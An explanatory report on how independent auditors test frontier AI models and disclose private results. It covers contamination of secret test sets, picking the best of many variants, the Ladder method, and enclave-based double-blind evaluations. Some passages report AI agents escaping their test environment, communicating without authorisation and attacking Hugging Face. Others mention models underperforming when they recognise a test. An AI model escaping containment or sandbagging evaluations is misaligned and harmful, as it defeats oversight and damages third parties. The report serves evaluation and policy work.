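# Independent AI auditors and the credible disclosure of private evaluation results

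## Who tests frontier AI models and who needs to know the results

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define them as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and test whether a new model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. In independent AI auditing, an organisation outside the company does this testing or checks the company's own tests.

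An auditor often learns things that few other people know, such as a score on a secret test, a weakness in a safeguard, or the existence of a stronger, unreleased model. Regulators want to act on such findings but often cannot repeat the tests themselves. The auditor and the model's developer each have reasons to withhold part of what they know. Credible disclosure means sharing a private result in a form that the recipient has good reason to believe.

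### Tests, scores and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, including the developer of the model being tested. A private test set contains questions or tasks, with answers, that the developer has not seen and the public cannot read.

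Scores matter because people attach consequences to them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure. The developer first measures whether a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of skill linked to severe harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety threshold is thus a score above which extra duties apply.

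The case for releasing a model that falls below the threshold for a dangerous capability is simple, because a model that cannot do something dangerous needs no safeguard against doing it. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* traced the boom in capability testing to this argument and quoted researchers who expected the argument to fail soon because models were reaching top scores on successive benchmarks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that by the summer of 2026 many frontier models had become too capable for routine cybersecurity benchmarks. The results that matter most therefore now tend to be near or above a threshold.

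Outsiders can examine an AI company as well as test its models. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures the properties of a model or of the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An "audit" is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An evaluator might find that a model solves 45% of a set of hacking tasks. An auditor would also want to know whether the company is about to release that version, whether staff already use a stronger one, whether the promised safeguards are running, and how easily a thief could copy the model. "Auditor" is the broader term and covers both kinds of work, while an organisation that only runs tests is an evaluator.

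Full audits in this sense did not yet exist when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, which they consider infeasible for now.

### An invented case: 180 tasks out of 400

In a hypothetical example used again in later calculations, an auditor holds 400 private tasks that measure a dangerous capability. The regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of them. A developer's new model solves 180, or 45%.

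Those 400 tasks are a sample of all the tasks of that kind that the auditor could have written, and another 400 would have produced a slightly different score. The standard formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.45 and n = 400, the margin is about 0.049, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 50%. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times with new tasks and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

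The upper end of the interval, before rounding, is 49.9%. The model is probably under the line, but solving 20 more tasks would have put it on the line. With only 100 tasks, the same score would have had an interval of roughly 35 to 55%, leaving it largely unclear whether the model was under the line. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, all of them new to the developer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, results near a decision threshold are among those that outside assessors most often choose to re-run.

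The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks. It does not account for a developer having seen some of the tasks, a model recognising a test and underperforming, or an auditor lacking the time to get the model's best performance. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

### What the four parties know, want and fear

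The developer, the auditor, the regulator and the developer's competitors all have a stake in the result, though the competitors take no part in the test.

| Party | Knows | Wants | Fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it built the model, the results of its own tests, what stronger models it has in-house | Release on schedule; the trust of customers and officials | Delay, costly safeguards, rivals copying its methods |
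| Auditor | The 400 tasks and the 180 successes, but little about how the developer trained the model | A correct finding that others believe; access to the next model | Exposure of its tasks; losing access |
| Regulator | The 50% rule, and whatever the others report | To know on which side of the line the model falls | Letting a dangerous model through, or holding back a harmless one |
| Competitors | The developer's products and publications | To learn how capable the model is and how the developer achieved it | Falling behind, or paying for precautions that a rival skips |

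The regulator's position is the weakest of the four. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6 because of concerns about cyberattacks, and officials were to approve access customer by customer. Hashim noted in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the government had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release, and that officials reportedly wanted the delay partly to finish building their own testing framework. Without a standard or a finished framework, officials must either block a model on suspicion or trust the developer's assurance that it is safe.

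Auditors fear losing access because developers mostly let them in voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two laws on AI auditors, has heard the same worry from evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asked what they leave unsaid to be invited back. Both remarks describe a motive that a regulator has to take into account, though neither is evidence that an auditor has slanted a report.

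### The auditors in 2026

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide independently test AI models, according to Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes laws on independent verification. Most of the prominent testing organisations are nonprofits.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how well models carry out long tasks, write software and hack without human help. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2022, and it became a separate organisation in December 2023. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* later reported that it had 20 employees. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives a more recent count of around 35, citing Business Insider. Barnes says that METR still cannot find enough researchers, although it has secured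 commitments of about $71 million and has advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Apollo Research, a British nonprofit, looks for models that deceive people or work covertly against their developers. SecureBio specialises in biology and tests whether models have skills that could help someone make a weapon.

Commercial firms do similar work for a fee. EquiStamp builds and runs evaluations. The consultancy Accenture, which has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside the company. The data company Scale AI became an evaluator for the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an arrangement in which a developer has the firm test its model and then chooses whether to share the results with the institute.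 A regulator that receives no results under such terms cannot tell whether the developer skipped the test or withheld results it disliked.

The main government testers are CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, both have examined models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But they doubt that governments can do all the testing alone, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists.

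Even the most ambitious arrangements involve few people. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. The following month, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's agreement covers a team of six for four months, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

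Auditors have even less time in ordinary testing before a release. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the model Astra but gave it four. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. An auditor who counts 180 successes after four days cannot rule out that a month of work would have produced 200.

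Demand for auditors rose sharply after the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during a safety test, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Business Standard reports that the attack lasted several days and that hundreds of agents eventually joined it. It was one of several break-ins at businesses and government websites that year by agents whose hacking skills developers were testing. The heads of the leading companies then pledged to bring in outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says that within two months evaluators went from a "sleepy corner" of the industry to its hoped-for rescuers. The incidents also weakened the case for testing models only shortly before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued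 that a capable model with the wrong aims will do harm during training or internal tests, before any customer sees it.

### Three ways for a secret to leak

The harm from disclosure depends on who learns what, and the first danger is that the developer learns the test questions. An auditor normally sends its tasks to the model through the developer's interface, so they pass through the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on them. Contamination, the exposure of a model or its developer to test material beforehand, can make the score too high or too low. Practice on the 400 tasks would raise it. If the test measures a dangerous capability, the developer would rather have a low score, and could get one by training the model to refuse exactly those tasks, which would leave the underlying skill in place.

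Competitors may learn what a model can do or how its developer built it, and this risk grows with the depth of the audit. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give assessors access to source code, training data and partly trained versions of models, as far as each evaluation needs them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests fully, because the techniques would reveal company-sensitive intellectual property. METR's published report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic lacked some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow that research down. That analysis would have interested rival laboratories, whether or not this was the reason for the redaction.

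Publishing evaluation results can also expose hazardous details. Developers already withhold their analyses of how someone might use a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and a precise account of how a tester got round a safeguard would show others how to do it. Some tests are themselves dangerous to publish. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, told Axios of a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities, which attackers could use if the benchmark were made public. A single vulnerability of this kind can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

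An auditor with deep access may hold all of these secrets at once, which makes it a target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the intruders obtained no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its security spending.

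### Between the developer's word and full publication

The developer's own report is the cheapest source of results. Developers know their systems best, and the Frontier Model Forum insists that outside assessments complement internal ones rather than replace them. But a bad score hurts the developer, which can release without the extra safeguards at 45% but not at 50%. Hobbhahn told Mint, in *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting safety work short to stay in the race.

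A developer can give a misleading account of its test results without lying. It chooses which version of a model to test, how rigorously to test it and which runs to describe, and outsiders can seldom tell from the published account whether it softened or left out a negative finding. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology, in which case even a scrupulous report will have gaps.

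Publishing everything would let anyone check the results, and Bommasani and colleagues think policy should often favour public disclosure, since journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm. But if the 400 tasks were published, they could no longer serve as a private test, and publishing the model's answers might teach the dangerous skill that the auditor was measuring. Much of the remaining material would mean little without expert interpretation. Still, these reasons justify less secrecy than companies practise. Brundage and colleagues accept that some omissions are legitimate but judge that legitimate omissions explain far from all the gaps in current reporting.

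The usual proposal is to let a few people see everything and vouch for a summary. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that some information should go only to a government agency or a certified auditor. Brundage and colleagues would send the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a redacted version, and the auditor would state whether the redactions are reasonable. In the hypothetical case, the regulator might then receive only an estimate of 45%, an interval of 40 to 50%, and a statement that the result is below the threshold. The regulator has not seen the tasks and may be unable to run the model, so how far it can rely on the result depends on how the auditor kept the tasks secret, how it ran the test, and what it stood to gain or lose by reporting the result.

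## Why test questions are kept secret and how secrecy is used up

A test score is useful to a regulator only if the model would do about as well on similar tasks that are new to it. Contamination, which here means training the model on the test's answers, can raise the score without making the model more capable. Suppose a model can solve 45% of tasks like the auditor's 400, and its developer has trained it on the answers to 60 of them. It will solve those 60 and about 153 of the other 340, for a total of 213, or 53%, which is above the regulator's 50% threshold. Training a model to refuse tasks has the opposite effect. A model that can solve 52% of such tasks but refuses 40 of the 400 will solve about 187, or 47%, and fall below the threshold.

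A developer can raise its score on a test without having the exact questions, by training on similar ones. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) gave three copies of a small language model further training that differed only in the share of examples (0%, 30% or 70%) taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the same site, with another AI model as judge. The copies' win rates against a fixed opponent were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena examples had not made the model better in general.

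LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set without human votes, so the gain may not carry over to the live site. That is a fair point about Chatbot Arena, but an auditor's private test set is usually fixed too, so the ArenaHard result is more relevant here.

### Leaks through the developer's own interface

Auditors already keep some questions out of use because a developer could log them and train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this risk as the reason why the owners of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3, a leading commercial model, only on the "semi-private" questions and never on the most secret, fully held-out ones.

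For example, Singh and colleagues report that a developer that serves its own model to Chatbot Arena receives every prompt users send to that model, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's computers can request only 20% of the data involving it. Some of these prompts stay useful, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

A single full run therefore exposes all 400 of the auditor's tasks, and after that their secrecy depends on the developer's promise not to use them. Technical protection is still being tried out. Google DeepMind (2026) is testing one of its smaller models on confidential benchmarks inside a privacy-preserving environment.

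### Ten tries at the same threshold

Repeated scoring can make a test misleading even if the developer never sees a question. Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each with a true success rate of 52%, and the auditor scores each on a fresh draw of 400 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.52 × 0.48/400), or about 2.5 percentage points, so each variant has roughly a 20% chance of scoring below 50%.

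The lowest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the developer can expect its lowest score to be about 52 − 1.54 × 2.5, or 48.2%. The chance that at least one of the ten falls below the threshold is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89%. If the developer releases the lowest-scoring variant and shows the regulator only that variant's score, every number in the report is accurate, but the model is still over the threshold.

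This calculation assumes that the ten errors are independent, which is why each variant needs its own 400 tasks, or 4,000 in all. If all ten variants took the same 400 tasks, their scores would tend to rise and fall together, and the developer would gain less by picking the lowest. The expected minimum is about 49.3% if the correlation between scores is 0.5, and 50.1%, just above the threshold, if it is 0.75.

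A regulator who knew about all ten tests could pool their 4,000 results. Since the variants have the same true rate, the pooled estimate would be near 52% with a margin of about 1.5 points, and the threshold would fall outside that margin. Alternatively, the auditor could retest the chosen variant on 400 new tasks. Its expected score would be 52%, because luck in the first test would not carry over to the second. Both remedies require someone to tell the regulator that the other nine tests took place.

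### The Ladder: publishing fewer scores

Reusing a fixed test set creates another problem, because a developer can use each score to design its next attempt. Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this in *The Ladder* on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Entrants submit predictions for a set of examples, and the organiser scores them against hidden answers.

Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack on tests with yes-or-no questions. The entrant submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each of these lists matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. In their experiment, the attack produced a strongly inflated score on the 4,000 hidden answers the organiser used to score entries, but the same entry did no better than chance on 8,000 other examples.

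Their remedy, the Ladder, limits how often the entrant learns anything new. It measures each entry by its error rate, so lower is better:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, η, and starts with no best score.
2. For each new entry, the organiser calculates the error rate on the hidden answers.
3. If this is lower than the best published score by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best.
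4. If it is not, the organiser publishes the old best score again.

For a dangerous capability, the share of tasks solved replaces the error rate, since the developer wants it to be low. With η at five percentage points, a first variant that scores 52% is published as 50%. A later variant that scores 48% does not beat 50% by five points, so the developer sees 50% again and cannot tell which variant scored lowest by luck.

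The Ladder works because an error rate can improve by a step of η only about 1/η times, however many entries arrive. Blum and Hardt prove that after t entries, scored on n hidden examples, the chance that the published best differs from the true best by more than ε + η is at most exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) + 1). With a well-chosen η, the error over k entries is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while under ordinary scoring it can grow as √(k/n). Going from ten entries to 1,000 can therefore multiply the ordinary error by ten, but with 400 examples it raises the Ladder's bound by only about 16%. Blum and Hardt also show that no method can reduce the error below the order of √(log(k)/n).

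At the scale of a typical private test, however, the guarantee is too loose for the regulator to tell 48% from 52%. For 400 tasks and ten entries, the expression comes to 0.27, or 27 percentage points, before its unknown constant is applied. The method did better in practice than the worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt tried a version that sets its own step size by requiring each improvement to exceed one standard error. It showed only a small bias under the attack, and on 1,785 real Kaggle entries it gave almost the same ranking as ordinary scoring.

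An entrant with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also tracks only the best result so far, whereas a regulator needs the score of the version on sale. It limits what leaks through scores but does not protect questions that have passed through the developer's computers.

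### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of picking the best score comes from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues assembled records of two million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers could test many unreleased variants on the site and leave the weaker scores unpublished. They attribute 27 such variants to Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the site's separate image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and they found none from academic laboratories.

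How much this helped is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but reported it inconsistently. Their main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while the summary of the same section gives about 100 points from ten. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of votes against the lower-rated model, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. Singh and colleagues also ran a live test with two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

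LMArena replied that the simulation only drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. By its own analysis, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, which corresponds to winning less than 52% of votes, and the advantage fades as new votes come in. It also said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, adds that the simulation does not distinguish finding a variant that is actually better, which is a proper use of a benchmark, from finding one that got lucky.

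The operators are right about that distinction, and they have the stronger argument about the size of the effect. They also point out that a gap of 17 points between identical models is within the margins of error. But a developer who tests many variants exploits chance differences like this one, which put the two models four places apart on a crowded leaderboard. The reply was weaker on unpublished scores. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first response skipped this point, which he considered the most interesting in the paper. Singh and colleagues also have an interest in the matter. Several work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they studied and, as they disclose, has submitted models to the site.

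The model on the leaderboard can also differ from the one the public gets, as it did with Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena acknowledged that Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version of a model an arbitrary identifier, so an evaluator can match a score to a product without learning how the developer built it.

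Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and cap the number of private variants a developer can test at once, for example at three. LMArena planned a milder rule, under which a released model's score is labelled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in if the developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. This suits a site whose users supply new questions for free. An auditor with 400 expert-written tasks doesn't have a free supply of new ones, and would do better to report how many variants it tested and what each one scored.

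### FrontierMath: when a developer pays for the questions

A developer can also get test questions by commissioning them. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems in advanced mathematics, built by the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for 300 of them and owns them, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI has both the questions and the solutions, except for 50 problems for which it was to receive only the questions.

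Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 and claimed a record FrontierMath score for the model. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that contributors had believed the questions and answers would stay fully private. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with contributors and promised to disclose funding and access from the start.

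The arrangement does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he told contributors and critics that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch had not run OpenAI's tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives innocent reasons why OpenAI's results might differ from Epoch's: better supporting software, more computing time or a different selection of problems. An outsider could not distinguish the effects of these from those of contamination.

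The 50 held-out problems are a weak check. Even if they were as difficult as the other 250, a model that scored around 50% on those 250 would have to score about 15 points lower on the held-out problems before Epoch could rule out chance as the explanation. OpenAI also has the held-out questions, and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them or write similar ones.

### Mistakes that outsiders cannot find

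Keeping test questions secret helps prevent cheating, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June and, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of the 350 and removing 12. The benchmark had been in use for about a year and a half. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public, so mathematicians outside the project had little chance of finding the mistakes.

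Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose after the correction while rankings stayed broadly similar. This is what one would expect if many of the official answers had been wrong, since every model would have lost marks for correct solutions. Such errors matter little to readers who only want to know which model is better, but they matter when a score is compared with a fixed threshold. If 40 of the auditor's 400 tasks had a wrong answer key, a model with a true rate of 52% would score about 47%, the same as if it had refused those 40 tasks, and the developer would have no reason to complain.

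A hidden test may also reward something other than what its name suggests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explored this by simulating a market of six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 customer groups over 40 monthly rounds. Each model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and "agentic" skill (carrying out tasks independently). Each benchmark and each customer group weights these abilities differently. Language models made the developers' decisions in some runs, and fixed rules did in others.

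Dave and colleagues compared five levels of privacy:

- all 13 benchmarks public;
- eight public, three partly private and two private;
- mostly private;
- all private;
- a control in which the results are private but the hidden questions give each ability the same weight as the public ones.

They measured the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it best matches. In the runs with language models, switching from all public to all private questions narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical benchmark mainly measures knowledge. Its hidden version shifted some weight to reasoning, where the developers had invested more, so scores went up but customers were no better off.

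This result depends heavily on how the researchers represented privacy. They treated it mainly as a change in the weights, along with a three-round reporting delay and some added noise. That one change in the weights represented contamination, practice on similar tasks and deliberately difficult hidden questions. When they kept the models' abilities fixed and rescored them with the hidden weights, they reproduced 93 to 96% of the effect in the rule-based runs. The finding is therefore close to a restatement of the weights they chose, and they offer it as a hypothesis to test on real benchmarks. It gives regulators good reason to ask what a secret test measures, but it doesn't show how often secrecy backfires.

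The same simulation includes a small comparison with an evaluator that earns money from the developers it scores. This evaluator charges for extra submissions, counts the best of up to ten, and gives paying developers early information about new benchmarks. Dave and colleagues ran the comparison with language models only twice. The average gap between scores and satisfaction widened both times, by 0.011 and 0.008. The market became less concentrated in those two runs and more concentrated in 30 rule-based runs, though the rule-based result could easily be chance. Because the researchers introduced all the changes at once, they cannot say which mattered. They also approximate the gain from taking the best of N tries as σ√(2 ln N), which at N = 10 is 2.15 standard errors, well above the exact figure of 1.54.

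### Publishing, inspecting and replacing questions

An auditor can publish questions once it has stopped using them. Anyone can then look for errors and judge whether the tasks measured what the auditor claimed. But this check comes after the regulator has made its decision, and old questions help developers practise for new ones, as the ArenaHard experiment showed. Some tasks, such as those built on unknown software vulnerabilities, are too dangerous to publish.

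Letting the regulator inspect a sample of the tasks allows a check before the decision and reveals much less. If 40 of the 400 tasks are faulty, an inspector who examines 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one faulty task. If only four are faulty, the chance drops to 19%, so a small sample is much better for finding widespread problems than isolated ones. The inspector must also be able to recognise a fault, which may need a specialist's time. Epoch says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. The auditor must also be free to show its questions. Epoch was not free to do so, because its agreement barred it from sharing OpenAI's problems with anyone else without written permission. A regulator would need to secure its right to inspect before a developer commissioned a test.

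Replacing questions regularly deals with exposure more directly. MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, does this for AILuminate, which tests whether AI systems give hazardous answers. The prompts are divided into a public practice test and a hidden official test, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. Developers can also take an online practice test that uses about half of the full benchmark set, according to *Technical Users*, so much of the material circulates before the official test. Under *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), MLCommons will replace prompts when the data show that they are becoming less useful. Signs of this include prompts that no longer separate good systems from bad, scores near the maximum, and results on different prompts that start to move together.

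Those signs are well suited to tests on which developers want high scores. But if a developer trained its model to fail a test of dangerous skills, the low scores would just make the questions look difficult. It would be safer to replace the questions in such tests after a set number of runs, regardless of the scores.

New questions also make results harder to compare over time. Singh and colleagues simulated a leaderboard of four models and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Removing one model at that point gave a different final ranking from keeping all four. Similarly, a score of 45% on 400 new tasks might mean something different from 45% on the old ones.

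An auditor could combine these measures by retiring 100 of its 400 tasks after each test, publishing the harmless ones among those retired, and showing the regulator a sample of the replacements. Scores on the 300 tasks it kept would help show whether the replacements were harder or easier, although those 300 would already have passed through the developer's computers at least once.

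## Running a secret test on a secret model

Testing a model through the developer's interface exposes the auditor's questions to the developer. The developer could instead send the auditor a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The auditor could then run the test on its own computers without showing the developer the questions. But the auditor would then have the model itself, and a thief or a careless employee could pass it on.

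Developers almost never take the risk of giving an outside evaluator readable frontier weights to protect a benchmark. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no developer that has done so. Evaluators rely instead on contracts and "zero-logging" arrangements, in which the developer promises not to store the prompts. But if an engineer saves a prompt by mistake, it can still end up in a later model's training data. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current methods of outside evaluation do particularly little to protect the evaluator's secrets.

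A third organisation could take both the model and the questions, run the test and delete everything. Both sides would then have to trust its staff, its security and its promise to delete. Secure enclaves replace much of that trust with trust in hardware.

### Enclaves, keys and attestation

A computer's operator can normally read everything in its memory. The operator can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and return fake results. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of the computer, guards against both.

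The chip keeps the enclave's contents private by encrypting everything the enclave holds in memory. It creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An operator who removed the memory or the disk would find only scrambled data.

Attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running, guards against someone switching the program. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find a different file that produces it. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The chip then signs the hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes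 certificates for its chips' keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

A matching hash shows an auditor only that the enclave is running a particular file. To find out what the file does, the auditor needs its source code and a reproducible build, a procedure that always turns the same source code into the same file. The auditor can then build the file, hash it and check that the hashes match. The auditor also sends a random number for the chip to include in the signed statement, which stops the operator from reusing an old statement. The statement also contains a new public key, which the auditor uses to encrypt its questions so that only that enclave can read them.

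The software must be harmless as well as identifiable. If the enclave allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the hashes. Trask and colleagues therefore call for an operating system that disables remote login, keyboard and screen. Nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect the lowest-level code on the chip, so users must assume the manufacturer and the operator will not collude against them.

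Enclaves can also fail without collusion. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks on enclaves that exploited side channels (indirect traces of a computation), sent malicious interrupts or made two memory addresses refer to the same place. Attestation helps once a flaw is known, because the signed statement identifies the software version and a user can refuse to send data to a faulty version.

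### The steps of a double-blind run

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the operator of the machine. A double-blind test has two customers, the developer and the auditor, who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on an open-source program that takes both balances, names the richer person, deletes the data and shuts down. Each checks the attestation before sending their balance.

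A model test is harder because the programs may be secret too. The developer's code can reveal how the model was built, and the auditor's code can reveal what the auditor is testing for. Each side may black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions on an agreed list. These functions do basic arithmetic, such as adding two grids of numbers, and cannot open a network connection. Since the functions are public, the trade secret is how the developer combines them. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list, so the auditor can approve the developer's code without reading those parts.

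Trask and colleagues set out the run in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs them, and the auditor prepares its questions and test code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That side pays, and gains only the power to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed hashes and checks them.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or mock test for the other to work with.
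5. Each side uploads its code, with any redactions, and its encrypted weights or questions.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side, or both, the two chose when they submitted their code.

The choice of recipient matters because a result can carry secrets out of the enclave. An auditor's program could copy pieces of the weights into its output using only arithmetic. If the developer received the output, the developer's code could hide the test questions there in the same way. The reviewers have to check for this, which is easier when the result is only a few characters long.

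### The pilot on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had tried this on one of its own models. DeepMind's partners were MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the nonprofit OpenMined, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that handles the uploads and approvals.

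The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip with its own protected mode. For AVERI's test, MLCommons provided prompts from the AILuminate reserve set, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Singapore's institute ran a second test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

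OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. AVERI decrypted the answers from its own test, and its staff graded them. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* says that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures, and that AVERI took no payment. The partners published the method but no score, so the public learned nothing about how safely the model behaves.

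Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they took this figure from Nvidia's measurements of the H100 and did not measure it in the pilot. They say the main obstacle was the human work of drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code, but they do not report how many hours this took or what it cost.

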